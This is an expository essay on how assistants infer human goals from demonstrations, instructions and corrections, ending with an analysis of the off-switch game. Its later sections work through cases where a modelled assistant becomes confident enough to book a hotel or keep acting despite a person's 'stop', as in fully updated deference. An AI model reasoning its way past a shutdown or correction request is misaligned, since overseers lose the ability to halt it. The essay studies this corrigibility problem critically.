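If q is the share of people who teach, the pragmatic robot averages 2q + 1.2(1 − q). This equals 1.6 when q is one half. For any b below 1/3, the literal robot averages 2(1 − b) and the pragmatic robot averages 1 + b with literal humans, so the two break even when:

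q = (1 − 3b) / (1 − b)

| Share who want A (b) | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot, teaching human | Pragmatic robot, literal human | Break-even share of teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 98% |
| 10% | 1.80 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 78% |
| 20% | 1.60 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 50% |
| 30% | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 14% |

Once b is above 1/3, the two robots act identically. The rarer the goal, the larger the share of people who must teach for the pragmatic robot to be the better choice, because it will more often misread someone who wanted the common thing. Lazarski and Fisac stress that their robot can be steered from any starting belief, and give a prior of 1% as an example. At that prior, the pragmatic robot earns more on average only if at least 98% of people teach.

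Averages don't show which people the errors affect, though. The literal robot fails everyone who wants A, however much they learn about it. The pragmatic robot fails people who don't know how it interprets them, but they can avoid this next time by putting the first block on top. This helps someone who uses the robot every day more than a stranger who uses it once. Being able to override an assistant matters even more for requests to shut down.

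In this example, the pragmatic robot puts its block on the side whatever the person does, since both shapes then need a block there. People can control the outcome because this move is predictable, whereas the literal robot cancels out the person's choice by making the opposite one. This control doesn't require sophisticated behaviour, since a robot that always put its block on the side without any reasoning would do equally well.

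The assistant can also combine literal and pragmatic interpretation. If it knows that a share q of people teach, it can use a speaker model that mixes the two kinds of human in that proportion. After a block on the side, its belief in A would be b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − q)/2), which passes one half exactly at the break-even share. The assistant would therefore switch behaviour at that share, and on average it would do at least as well as the better of the purely literal and purely pragmatic assistants. However, when Milli and Dragan tested an assistant with a mixed model on demonstrations by real people, it was no more accurate, even though the model predicted those people better.

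### Why a better model of people can give worse inferences

In their second result, Milli and Dragan prove that a better model of how people behave doesn't always make an assistant better at working out what they want. Their example has two goals and three possible actions, which fit the case of the guest at the dinner table.

Suppose a researcher records what nine guests say. Of the three who want the trout, two say "the trout" and one says "the fish". Of the six who want the pie, four say "the pie" and two say "the fish". The researcher compares two speaker models. Both correctly predict that guests who want the trout say "the fish" a third of the time, but their predictions differ for guests who want the pie.

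| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guests who want the pie say "the fish" | 1/3 of the time | 2/3 of the time |
| Guests who want the pie say "the pie" | 2/3 of the time | 1/3 of the time |
| Probability of everything the nine guests said, given their goals | (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ | (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ |
| Belief in the pie after "the fish", starting from even odds | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability of the nine guests' true goals, given what they said | 1/8 | 4/27 |

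Model 1 matches the guests' behaviour exactly and makes the record four times as probable as model 2 does, but it is worse at inferring the goals. Both models correctly infer the goals of the guests who named a dish, so the difference comes from the three who said "the fish". One of them wanted the trout and two wanted the pie. Model 1 gives each true goal a probability of 1/2, so the probability it gives to all three is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Model 2 gives the trout 1/3 and the pie 2/3, so the probability it gives to all three is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148.

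Milli and Dragan's paper gives this last figure as (1/3)(2/3)³, or about 0.099, which is less than 1/8 and would contradict the claim. This appears to be a misprint, because the paper's data contain only two such guests and the corrected value gives the result the proof requires.

The example depends on both models starting from a wrong prior of even odds, when in fact twice as many guests wanted the pie. Model 2 exaggerates how often those guests say "the fish", which happens to compensate for the wrong prior. If both models started from the true proportions, model 1 would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and model 2 would score 16/125 (0.128), so the better predictor would also be better at inference.

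The general claim still holds despite this objection. A speaker model is scored on how well it predicts everything people say, including words unrelated to their goal. One model might predict very accurately how often guests say "please" but be slightly wrong about when they say "the fish". Another might be unable to predict "please" but be right about "the fish". The first could easily predict whole sentences better, yet an assistant using the second would pass the right dish more often. A designer who selects a speaker model by how well it predicts instructions may therefore select the wrong one. Milli and Dragan mention fitting models directly to how well they recover people's goals, but note that this is harder to compute.

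Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a pessimistic and an optimistic answer to the question of how far a slightly wrong model of a person can lead an assistant astray. Their assistant picks the reward function that makes the person's recorded behaviour most probable. They prove that when actions can vary continuously, for any record of behaviour and any assumed model, there is a possible human who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose reward function the assistant would get badly wrong. This human departs from the model on exactly the actions in the record, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

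The optimistic result also assumes a kind of smoothness. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone choose it over vanilla, raising it further must never make them switch back. Under this assumption, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the model's average prediction error. Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people will improve reward inference, though they also found a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption.

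This doesn't conflict with Milli and Dragan's example. A better model lowers the limit on how wrong the assistant can be, but the assistant's actual error can still rise within that limit. The limit also depends on a measure of prediction error that becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something people do. This happens when a pragmatic assistant is certain that nobody would keep to the pavement when the grass is allowed, but is dealing with a literal human who might. In that case, the theorem sets no limit on its error.

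## Tests of learning systems on demonstrations, instructions and corrections from people

The proofs about literal and pragmatic assistants assume that people behave as the models predict. To find out what happens when they don't, researchers give participants a goal, record what they do or say, and measure how well a learning system can recover the goal.

### Demonstrations

Milli and Dragan used routes that Ho and colleagues had collected for a 2016 paper. Sixty people moved across a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid also had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. That gives eight possible reward functions, and the assistant had to identify the right one from a person's route.

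Participants earned two cents per point. One group scored points only for their own route. The other group knew that another person would see their route before crossing a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the participant's bonus. People in the second group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over the same safe tiles several times.

The pragmatic assistant assumed that people choose each step with this reward in mind, while the literal assistant counted only the first term:

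r′ = r + κ × (b_after − b_before)

Here r is the number of points from the step, b is the probability that a literal assistant assigns to the true reward function, and κ is how much the person cares about teaching.

With the second group, the pragmatic assistant was slightly less accurate than the literal assistant, though the difference was not statistically significant. It should have done better, because it modelled the task those people had and used settings that a study had chosen to match these demonstrations. It also did worse than the literal assistant with people who were not trying to teach, as the payoff ranking predicts.

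When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic assistant did better than the literal one. The problem was therefore that the real participants didn't match the model. Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group had behaved as the literal model predicts. When they compared how well the two models fitted each person, the teaching model fitted better for only 70.0% of that group, while the literal model fitted better for 89.7% of the other group.

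The 70% figure is rough. If each group had about 30 people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 85%. Someone who fit the model poorly may still have been trying to teach, but in a way the model doesn't cover.

Milli and Dragan then simulated a population in which 70% of people taught and the rest were literal. The pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. In a second simulation, each person followed the teaching model on some steps and the literal model on others. An even split fitted the real participants best as a group, and when every simulated person used that split, the pragmatic assistant was 97% accurate. When each simulated person had a split fitted to one real participant, accuracy fell to 90% again. Differences between people therefore lowered accuracy more than the average amount of teaching did.

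This explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic assistant that was 90% accurate would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the teaching model in other, unknown ways, and that the literal assistant is more robust to those too.

One clue about these departures is that a mixture of 1% of one model and 99% of the other fitted people's actions far better than either model alone. Adding 1% of a second model barely changes the predictions, except for actions that the first model treats as almost impossible, so people must have done some things that each model nearly rules out. An assistant that sees such an action can wrongly reject the true goal, much as the RSA listener did with "delete all". But this can't be the whole explanation either, since giving the pragmatic assistant a mixed model did not make it more accurate.

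The test also scored a guess with one wrong colour the same as a guess with all three wrong, so it doesn't show how serious either assistant's mistakes would have been.

### Instructions and descriptions

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models a speaker who wants the listener to act well, whereas the basic RSA speaker wants the listener to believe something true. In its example, a guide advises tourists on picking mushrooms. Green mushrooms are worth 2 points and blue ones −2. Spots add 1 point, stripes subtract 1, and being red or solid makes no difference. Each patch has three of the nine possible kinds, and the tourist picks one. The guide can see the first patch but not any later ones.

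The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "spots are worth 1". A literal listener follows an instruction if that mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random. After a description, the listener favours mushrooms that look good on that information. The value of a message to the guide is:

U = (1/H) × (expected reward in this patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (expected reward in a later patch)

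H, the horizon, is the number of patches the tourist will visit. The next table shows this formula's results, using the paper's settings for the literal listener, for a patch with a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2).

| Message | Tourist visits 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
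| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The instruction is best for a tourist who will stop after this patch, but it helps little in later patches because only a third of them have a spotted red mushroom. "Green is worth 2" is useless in this patch because nothing there is green, but it is the best of the three utterances for a tourist with three more patches to visit.

This speaker need not tell the truth. For the tourist who visits two patches, the false message "spots are worth 2" would score 0.81, because it makes the listener more likely to pick spotted mushrooms.

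Sumers and colleagues then had people play the guide. The 99 participants who passed the checks advised 28 tourists each, choosing each message from menus of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions. They preferred instructions for tourists who would visit one patch and descriptions for those who would visit two or four. The researchers gave the resulting 2,772 messages to several listeners and calculated how well each listener would do in new patches. The pragmatic listeners worked backwards from the message to the values of colours and textures. A listener who knew all the values would average 1.75.

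| Listener | Average reward in new patches |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes the guide is thinking of 1 patch | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes the guide is thinking of 4 patches | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows how many patches the tourist will visit | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number from the message | 0.94 |

Oddly, inferring the number of patches worked slightly better than knowing it. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to participants not following the theory perfectly. Someone advising a tourist with four patches might still have been thinking only about the first, and their choice of message type could reveal this.

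The average combines very different results for the two types of message. Compared with a literal reading, the pragmatic reading gained 0.42 points per instruction and lost 0.07 per description. A literal listener who hears "take the spotted red one" learns nothing about any other mushroom, while a pragmatic listener infers that this mushroom was probably the best of the three and that spots are therefore probably better than stripes. With a description, the literal listener learns the exact value of one feature. The pragmatic listener trusts that value less because it assumes that the guide chose the number for its effect. This caution was misplaced, since participants nearly always told the truth, even when a false message would have worked better.

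Based on these figures, a listener who took instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would probably have averaged about 0.97. Sumers and colleagues suggest building a preference for truth into the speaker model, which could have a similar effect.

Another test used listeners that went on learning from the mushrooms they picked. Fifty-seven percent of the instructions named a kind that wasn't the best overall, usually because the best kind wasn't in the patch. The literal listener kept taking the named kind even after its picks had shown that another was better. Over 25 picks, it fell 10.23 points short of perfect choices, compared with 9.55 for the pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon and 12.14 for a learner with no advice.

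The researchers chose the value of the speaker's rationality parameter that worked best on these same messages. This probably matters little, since the pragmatic listener beat the literal one at every value they tried. The menus are a bigger concern because they gave the listener a complete list of the messages the guide could have sent, which listeners never have in ordinary speech.

### Requests in people's own words

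*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) uses a flight-booking game that comes closer to ordinary speech. Pairs of online workers played a customer and an assistant. The customer was given preferences over eight flight features, such as airline, price and number of stops, which the assistant couldn't see. In each round, both saw three flights, and the assistant could either book one or ask the customer for a request. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking lost 20, so customers had a reason to reveal preferences that would also apply in later rounds. Customers could type anything, and their requests ranged from "jetblue one" and "anything but american" to several sentences about their tastes. Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 requests.

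Their model assumes that a request can do two jobs:

P(u | θ) = α × P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

θ is the customer's preferences. P_action is the probability of saying u in order to get the best flight on offer, and P_reward is the probability of saying it to describe those preferences. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5. Suppose the customer picks an expensive JetBlue flight by saying "the JetBlue flight". The choice alone suggests that they might like expensive flights, but the words suggest that the airline mattered more. They may still prefer to pay less.

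The researchers tested the inferred preferences on new sets of three flights, where a random guess would be right 33% of the time. A model that inferred preferences only from the flight the customer wanted chose correctly 52.8% of the time. One that treated the customer's words only as a description of preferences scored 57.8%, and a model that combined the two approaches scored 59.1%. The combined model's score is about what one would get by knowing three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the rest.

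Versions of the model that inferred preferences straight from the words, without estimating how likely a speaker was to choose them, did 5 to 6 points worse. One of these versions was trained directly to recover the preferences. Milli and Dragan had suggested this kind of training to avoid the gap between predicting behaviour and inferring goals, but it didn't help here.

An assistant that always knew which of the two jobs to focus on would have scored 62.9%. The right focus is hard to tell from the words alone, because someone who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general or may just be using the name to pick out a flight.

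The test is easier than real use in two ways. The researchers assigned the preferences, so customers had a complete list of their tastes in front of them. The evaluation also used only the 91 highest-scoring games out of 813, in which the players had understood each other best. This left out most of the people who communicate badly, with whom an assistant's model is most likely to fail.

### Combining words with actions

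People often leave an instruction vague because their actions make the meaning clear. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) tests CLIPS, a system that infers a person's goal from both their instructions and their actions. In the test puzzles, a person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and a robot can fetch keys and open doors. The person might say "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys.

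For each gem, CLIPS computes a plan that the person and the robot could carry out together. It then calculates how probable the person's moves and words would be if they had that plan in mind, using a language model to estimate the probability of the words. Finally, it chooses the action with the best expected result across all the goals that remain possible. It can therefore help while the goal is still uncertain, for example by opening a door that leads to two of the likely gems.

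CLIPS has to leave its own past actions out of the evidence. Otherwise, if it had been standing still, it might infer that the person had chosen a goal that didn't require its help.

Tan and colleagues compared CLIPS with simpler methods on 30 gem puzzles and 25 household tasks, such as setting a table. They also asked 100 people to judge the gem puzzles.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal, gems | Share of chosen help that was right, gems | Probability given to the true goal, household |
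|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Human judges | 0.67 | 0.83 | not tested |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Most efficient literal reading of the instruction | infers no goal | 0.65 | infers no goal |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | not tested |

GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could process images, is now several generations old, so its score doesn't show what current models can do.

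CLIPS's inferences about goals correlated with the average human judgment at 0.93. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reported a correlation of 0.96 for an earlier version, which inferred a team's goal as an outside observer. In both studies, the researchers wrote the instructions and designed the situations. In the 2024 tests of how much CLIPS helped, the person was a simulation that followed a joint plan, much like the model of people built into CLIPS. The results therefore show that combining words with actions works well when the model of the person is roughly right, but not how often it is right. CLIPS also checked every possible goal one by one, which is feasible for four gems but not for everything a user might want from their inbox.

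### Why the results point different ways

Pragmatic reasoning helped a lot with instructions but not with demonstrations, partly because "literal" means different things in the two studies. The literal assistant in the grid test already treated a route as evidence of what the person valued, while the literal listener in the mushroom study obeyed an instruction without inferring anything about the person's values. The gain of 0.42 therefore includes the benefit of treating an instruction as evidence at all.

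Descriptions are a closer match to the grid test, because the literal listener does learn about values from them. The pragmatic reading of descriptions did slightly worse than the literal one, as it had with demonstrations.

This explanation fits the flight game less well. The simpler versions of that model also treated the customer's words as evidence of their preferences, yet modelling how speakers choose their words still improved accuracy by 5 to 6 points.

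The tasks also differed in how many ways people could depart from the model's predictions. The mushroom guides had 25 messages to choose from, while a route consists of many steps and allows detours and loops. A guide's message earns points only through what the tourist does with it, but a route both earns points and informs the learner, so the assistant has to guess how each person balances the two.

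In the mushroom study, an instruction also suggested that the guide was thinking about one patch, while a description suggested that they were thinking further ahead. A route may offer fewer clues about whether the person is teaching, which could be why a mixed model helped with the messages but not with the routes. Nobody has tested this directly by giving a group of people the same goals and asking some to demonstrate and others to instruct.

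Designers have the most reason to use pragmatic inference when an instruction's literal meaning covers only the present situation and the assistant will have to act in other situations. They have less reason to use it when people have already stated their preferences outright.

### Corrections as choices

A correction is a response to something the assistant has just done, so its meaning depends on what that was. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a correction, along with many other kinds of feedback, as a choice from a set of options:

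P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is what the person did, and the sum covers every option c′ they had. ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that an option stands for, r is the person's reward function, and β is the rationality parameter. This is the softmax rule from the RSA model, with rewards in place of the listener's beliefs. Jeon and colleagues describe the version for language as equivalent to RSA.

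| What the person does | Other options | Robot behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the robot's arm | Any other push | The planned movement, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Any other instruction | A random choice among the routes that avoid the rug |
| Punishes the robot | Rewarding it | What the person had expected it to do |

The last row reflects experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot based on how well it did compared with what they expected. A robot that treated punishment as a fixed score would misunderstand someone who punished a decent performance because they had expected a better one.

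If correcting an assistant counts as a choice, so does not correcting it, and a person who watches without interfering provides some evidence that they are happy with what it is doing. Jeon and colleagues give the example of an off switch, where someone who leaves a robot running has chosen the movement it was about to make.

How much a robot can learn from whether a person corrects it depends on how much effort a correction takes. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup at medium height, and assigns equal probability to the person wanting it at that height or lower. The person loses 1 point if the height is wrong and 0.5 points for the effort of pushing the arm down, and β, which measures how consistently people choose the higher-scoring action, is 2. Someone who wants the cup lower does nothing 27% of the time, and someone who is happy with the height does nothing 95% of the time. If the person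 pushes, the robot's probability that they want the cup lower rises from 50% to 94%. If they do nothing, it falls to 22%.

If the person would have to get up to reach the arm, at a penalty of 1.5 points, silence is much weaker evidence, and the probability falls only to 42%.

Learning from repeated silence is riskier. Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that each one is a separate choice. In the first version of the example, the probability that the person wants the cup lower would fall to 2% after three silent trips. But if the person was looking at their phone the whole time, their silence carried no information. Similarly, a user who doesn't complain for a month about how an assistant files their emails may be satisfied, or may not have opened the folder.

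An assistant can make similar errors when it is wrong about what other options a person had. Jeon and colleagues point out that this can happen because the assistant doesn't observe those options. They also suggest treating the type of feedback as evidence, since someone who turns a robot off has decided not to correct it or explain. The assistant could learn more from the same action this way, but only if the person really had those options. For example, a user may press "undo" because they can't find where to leave a comment, and the assistant could wrongly infer that they chose not to explain.

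### Corrections for reasons the assistant hasn't considered

In the cup example, the person cares only about height. Suppose instead that the cup is tilting, and the person grabs the arm to straighten the cup and happens to push it down. A robot whose hypotheses cover only height will still be 94% sure that the person wants the cup lower, and will carry it lower from then on.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, call this unintended learning. In one example, a person tried to keep a mug upright, but the robot's model included only the mug's distance from the table. The robot kept changing its estimate of how much the person cared about that distance, and its movements began to oscillate. Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, because that uncertainty covers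 only which of the robot's hypotheses is right, not whether any of them is.

Their remedy is to infer the rationality parameter β along with the person's preferences, instead of fixing it in advance. If the person's behaviour looks close to random under every hypothesis, the most likely value of β is low. When β is zero, all hypotheses predict the behaviour equally well, so the robot's beliefs about the person's preferences don't change.

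We can add a simplified version of this idea to the cup example. Suppose the robot assigns a prior probability of 40% to each of the two heights and 20% to "some other reason", under which a push and silence are equally likely. After a push, it assigns a probability of 71% to the person wanting the cup lower and 24% to some other reason, which may be enough doubt to make it ask.

The full calculation was too slow to run while someone was pushing the robot, so Bobu and colleagues used a shortcut. The robot compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about. Suppose only downward force changes the cup's height. If someone pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 1, height explains most of the push. If the sideways force is 10, the person was probably trying to do something else. The estimate of β is inversely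 proportional to the squared force of the actual push minus that of the smallest push. This difference is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second, so the second estimate is a hundred times lower and the robot learns less from the push.

In a test with 12 people, estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature the person was trying to correct. Pushes meant to correct other features still changed the features in the model, so a robot that learned from every push would have inferred preferences that people didn't have.

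Another 12 people guided the robot's arm as it carried a cup past a laptop. The robot's hypotheses about their goal included protecting the laptop but not keeping the cup away from the person's body. When people were trying to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct hypothesis. When they were trying to keep the cup away from their own body, the robot had low confidence in every hypothesis.

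The method failed when the person was in a different position. Some of the routes that avoided the person's body now happened to avoid the laptop too, so the robot became confident that the person was concerned about the laptop. The same could happen to an assistant that writes emails. Suppose a user deletes a client's name from a subject line because the deal is confidential, and the assistant has hypotheses only about tone and length. Deleting the name also shortens the line, so "prefers short subject lines" fully explains the edit. The assistant then has no evidence that its hypotheses are missing something, and may put the next client's name in a short subject line.

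Adding hypotheses helps only up to a point. Bobu and colleagues note that a robot with more hypotheses is more likely to find one that fits any single correction, even if the true reason is not among them. The robot may need many varied corrections to detect that none of its hypotheses explains them all.

When the robot notices that it can't explain a correction, Bobu and colleagues suggest different responses for different settings. If it is working on a task with the person, it could stop and ask. If it is doing its own task near someone, it might discard the correction and carry on. Discarding seems risky, since the person may have corrected the robot because they noticed something it can't represent. The robot can also comply with a correction it doesn't understand. The email assistant could leave the client's name out of that subject line, draw no conclusion about the user's taste, and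 ask whether to do the same next time.

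## Proofs about obeying a request to shut down

An assistant that treats "stop" purely as evidence of what a person wants will stop only if that evidence is strong enough. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple assistance game to study when the evidence is strong enough. The assistant is considering one action, such as booking a hotel. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the assistant off.

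U is the action's value to the person. Switching off has a value of 0, so a negative U means the person is better off without the action. The person knows U, but the assistant knows only how probable each value is.

### Why waiting pays if people make no mistakes

A person who never makes mistakes allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields either U or 0, whichever is larger, written max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be below the value of acting or the value of switching off:

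E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the assistant thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. This holds even if the assistant is 99% sure the person will like the action.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks the booking's value to Alice, U, is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 points on average. If it waits for Alice to decide, there is a 60% chance that she will approve, and a booking she approves is worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 points come from the bad bookings she prevents.

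This works only because Alice's answer depends on U. If lightning switched the assistant off half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 5 points. A speaker model gives the chance that Alice says "stop" at each value of U, so the assistant's willingness to be switched off depends on its model of how people talk.

### When people sometimes give the wrong answer

Suppose, for illustration, that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the value of U. She then approves good hotels with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e, so waiting is worth:

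18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e

This drops below 10 when e exceeds 8/26, or about 0.31. Above that threshold, the assistant prefers to book without waiting. It also wouldn't treat an unprompted "stop" as decisive, because the average value of U would still be positive after it heard the word.

More generally, let G be the mean of max(U, 0) and L the mean of max(−U, 0). Here, G is 18 and L is 8. Acting is worth G − L, and waiting is worth (1 − e)G − eL. An assistant that would otherwise act prefers to wait only if e is below L / (G + L). This threshold falls quickly as the assistant becomes more confident that Alice will like the hotel. The last row of the table is Neth's example.

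| Values of U the assistant considers equally likely | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Error rate above which it prefers to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26e | 31% |
| −25 to 75 | 25 | 28.1 − 31.3e | 10% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41e | 1.2% |

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, and an assistant with the beliefs in the last row hears her say "stop". Its probability that she is better off without the hotel rises from 10% to 68%. The assistant now thinks she is probably right, but it still expects the booking to be worth 11 points on average, because it believes a bad hotel would cost her at most 10 points and a good one could be worth 90. Like the literal robot in the Tetris example, it started out too sure for one signal to change what it does. A second "stop" would lower the average to about −4, but only if the assistant treated it as independent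 of the first.

People are less likely to make mistakes when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use the softmax rule, under which a person allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 10, Alice gets 14% of the answers wrong in Russell's example, but mostly about hotels that make little difference to her. Waiting is then worth 16.5 points, compared with 14.4 if the same number of mistakes were spread evenly. But for the assistant in the last row, waiting for Alice is worth 39.5 and acting is worth 40, so it still prefers to act.

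If the assistant's belief about U follows a normal distribution, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the belief, and π′(U) is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with U. C is the event that the person overrules the assistant's best guess. The case for waiting is stronger when the assistant is more uncertain, provided that people's answers follow their interests, and weaker when it has a strong prior opinion.

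*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for any belief about U and for different error rates on good and bad actions. It shows that the two kinds of error have different effects. If Alice never approves a bad hotel, she can reject 44% of the good ones before Russell's assistant would rather act alone. If she never rejects a good hotel, waiting is at least as good as acting however many bad ones she approves, because the assistant would have booked those anyway. An assistant that learned how often its user makes each kind of error would therefore give less weight to "stop" from a cautious person who often halts good actions.

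Sometimes an assistant should discount a stop request. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But an assistant with a mistaken view of an adult's preferences would use the same reasoning to discount the adult's request.

### Fully updated deference

In these proofs, the assistant waits because it is uncertain about what a person wants, and learning reduces that uncertainty. Once the assistant has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to let the person correct it. An article on the website Arbital calls this objection the problem of fully updated deference.

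If the assistant has learned the right thing, this may do little harm. But suppose it began with the beliefs in the table's first row, then mistook a month of silence from Alice for satisfaction and ended up with the beliefs in the last row. A month ago, it would have obeyed a "stop" from someone who is wrong 5% of the time, but now it would not, although Alice is as reliable as before. Its faulty model of her silence has made it overconfident, so it discounts her attempt to correct the mistake.

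In a comment on Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), a reader argues that human error matters little if the assistant knows exactly how people err. On this view, problems come from a wrong model of how people act or a wrong prior over what they value. Neth also notes, citing Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), that misspecification can make deference fail. Neth adds that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly. If the assistant's obedience depends on its prior, designers must get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

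Designers can't solve this by making the assistant permanently unsure. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, assistants were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave them a stronger incentive to wait but made them less useful, especially when they had many actions to choose from.

Neth also questions whether an assistant would choose to hear from Alice. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, but his proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case might turn down information because it could be misleading. Exact updating also takes too much computation in general, so a realistic agent couldn't be certain of updating this way.

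An agent that values information might still reject a veto. At an error rate of 2%, the assistant in the last row values waiting at 39.7, because waiting means doing what Alice says. It values hearing her answer and then deciding for itself at 40, the same as acting at once, because it would book the hotel whatever she said.

### What "stop" refers to

The off-switch game has only one action, so "stop" can have only one meaning. In a longer job, "stop" might mean stopping the current step, the current task or everything.

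Freedman and Gleave extend the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions. Suppose the assistant proposes the first action and the person tells it to shut off. In a single-round game, it would comply. In the 100-round game, it in effect interprets "shut off" as a rejection of the first action only. It concludes that the second might still be good, so it does nothing for the rest of the round and then proposes the second.

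Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the person also say "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the assistant on. Someone who wanted a different action would say "wait", so "shut off" now implies that nothing else is worth doing. The assistant therefore has no reason to stay on. This is the same inference as in the trout and pie example.

The fix relies on people choosing carefully between the two phrases. Suppose an assistant is clearing out an inbox and thinks the person is equally likely to want it to skip this email, abandon the clear-out or shut down. It assumes that people who want either of the first two say "stop" half the time, while those who want a shutdown say "shut down" nine times in ten and "stop" otherwise. When it hears "stop", it calculates the probability that the person wants a shutdown as 0.1/1.1, or 9%. But someone who has just seen important emails disappear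 might shout "stop" whichever of the three they wanted, and then the probability should be 33%. The assistant is most likely to interpret the word too narrowly in an emergency, when people have the least time to choose a precise phrase.

The reason for the request matters as well. Alice might say "stop" because the booking is a mistake, because she wants to look at the screen, or because the phone rang. She wants the assistant to stop in all three cases, but only the first reason is strong evidence about U. An assistant that correctly allows for the other two will treat "stop" as weaker evidence that the booking is bad. If its model of the decision includes only the value of the booking, understanding more accurately why people say "stop" can make the assistant less likely to comply. To avoid this, the designer would have to include the value of being able to pause.

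Freedman and Gleave also consider the effort of answering. People are likely to make more mistakes when they judge long plans, so an assistant could ask about one small step at a time. But a robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be practically useless. In the table's last row, waiting for an error-free person gains only half a point, so the assistant won't ask if the effort of answering outweighs that gain for Alice. It may still switch off if she tells it to without being asked. Freedman and Gleave add that the assistants that fail the strict test in their examples mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the action the person rejected.

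### When the assistant knows something the person doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Carey with relaxing the assumption that the person and the assistant have exactly the same payoffs. They keep that assumption but drop another, which is that the person knows everything the assistant knows. In their File Deletion Game, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

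| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. With version 1.0, the person expects the code to be worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and stops it. With version 2.0, they expect (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and allow it. The average payoff across both versions is 1.

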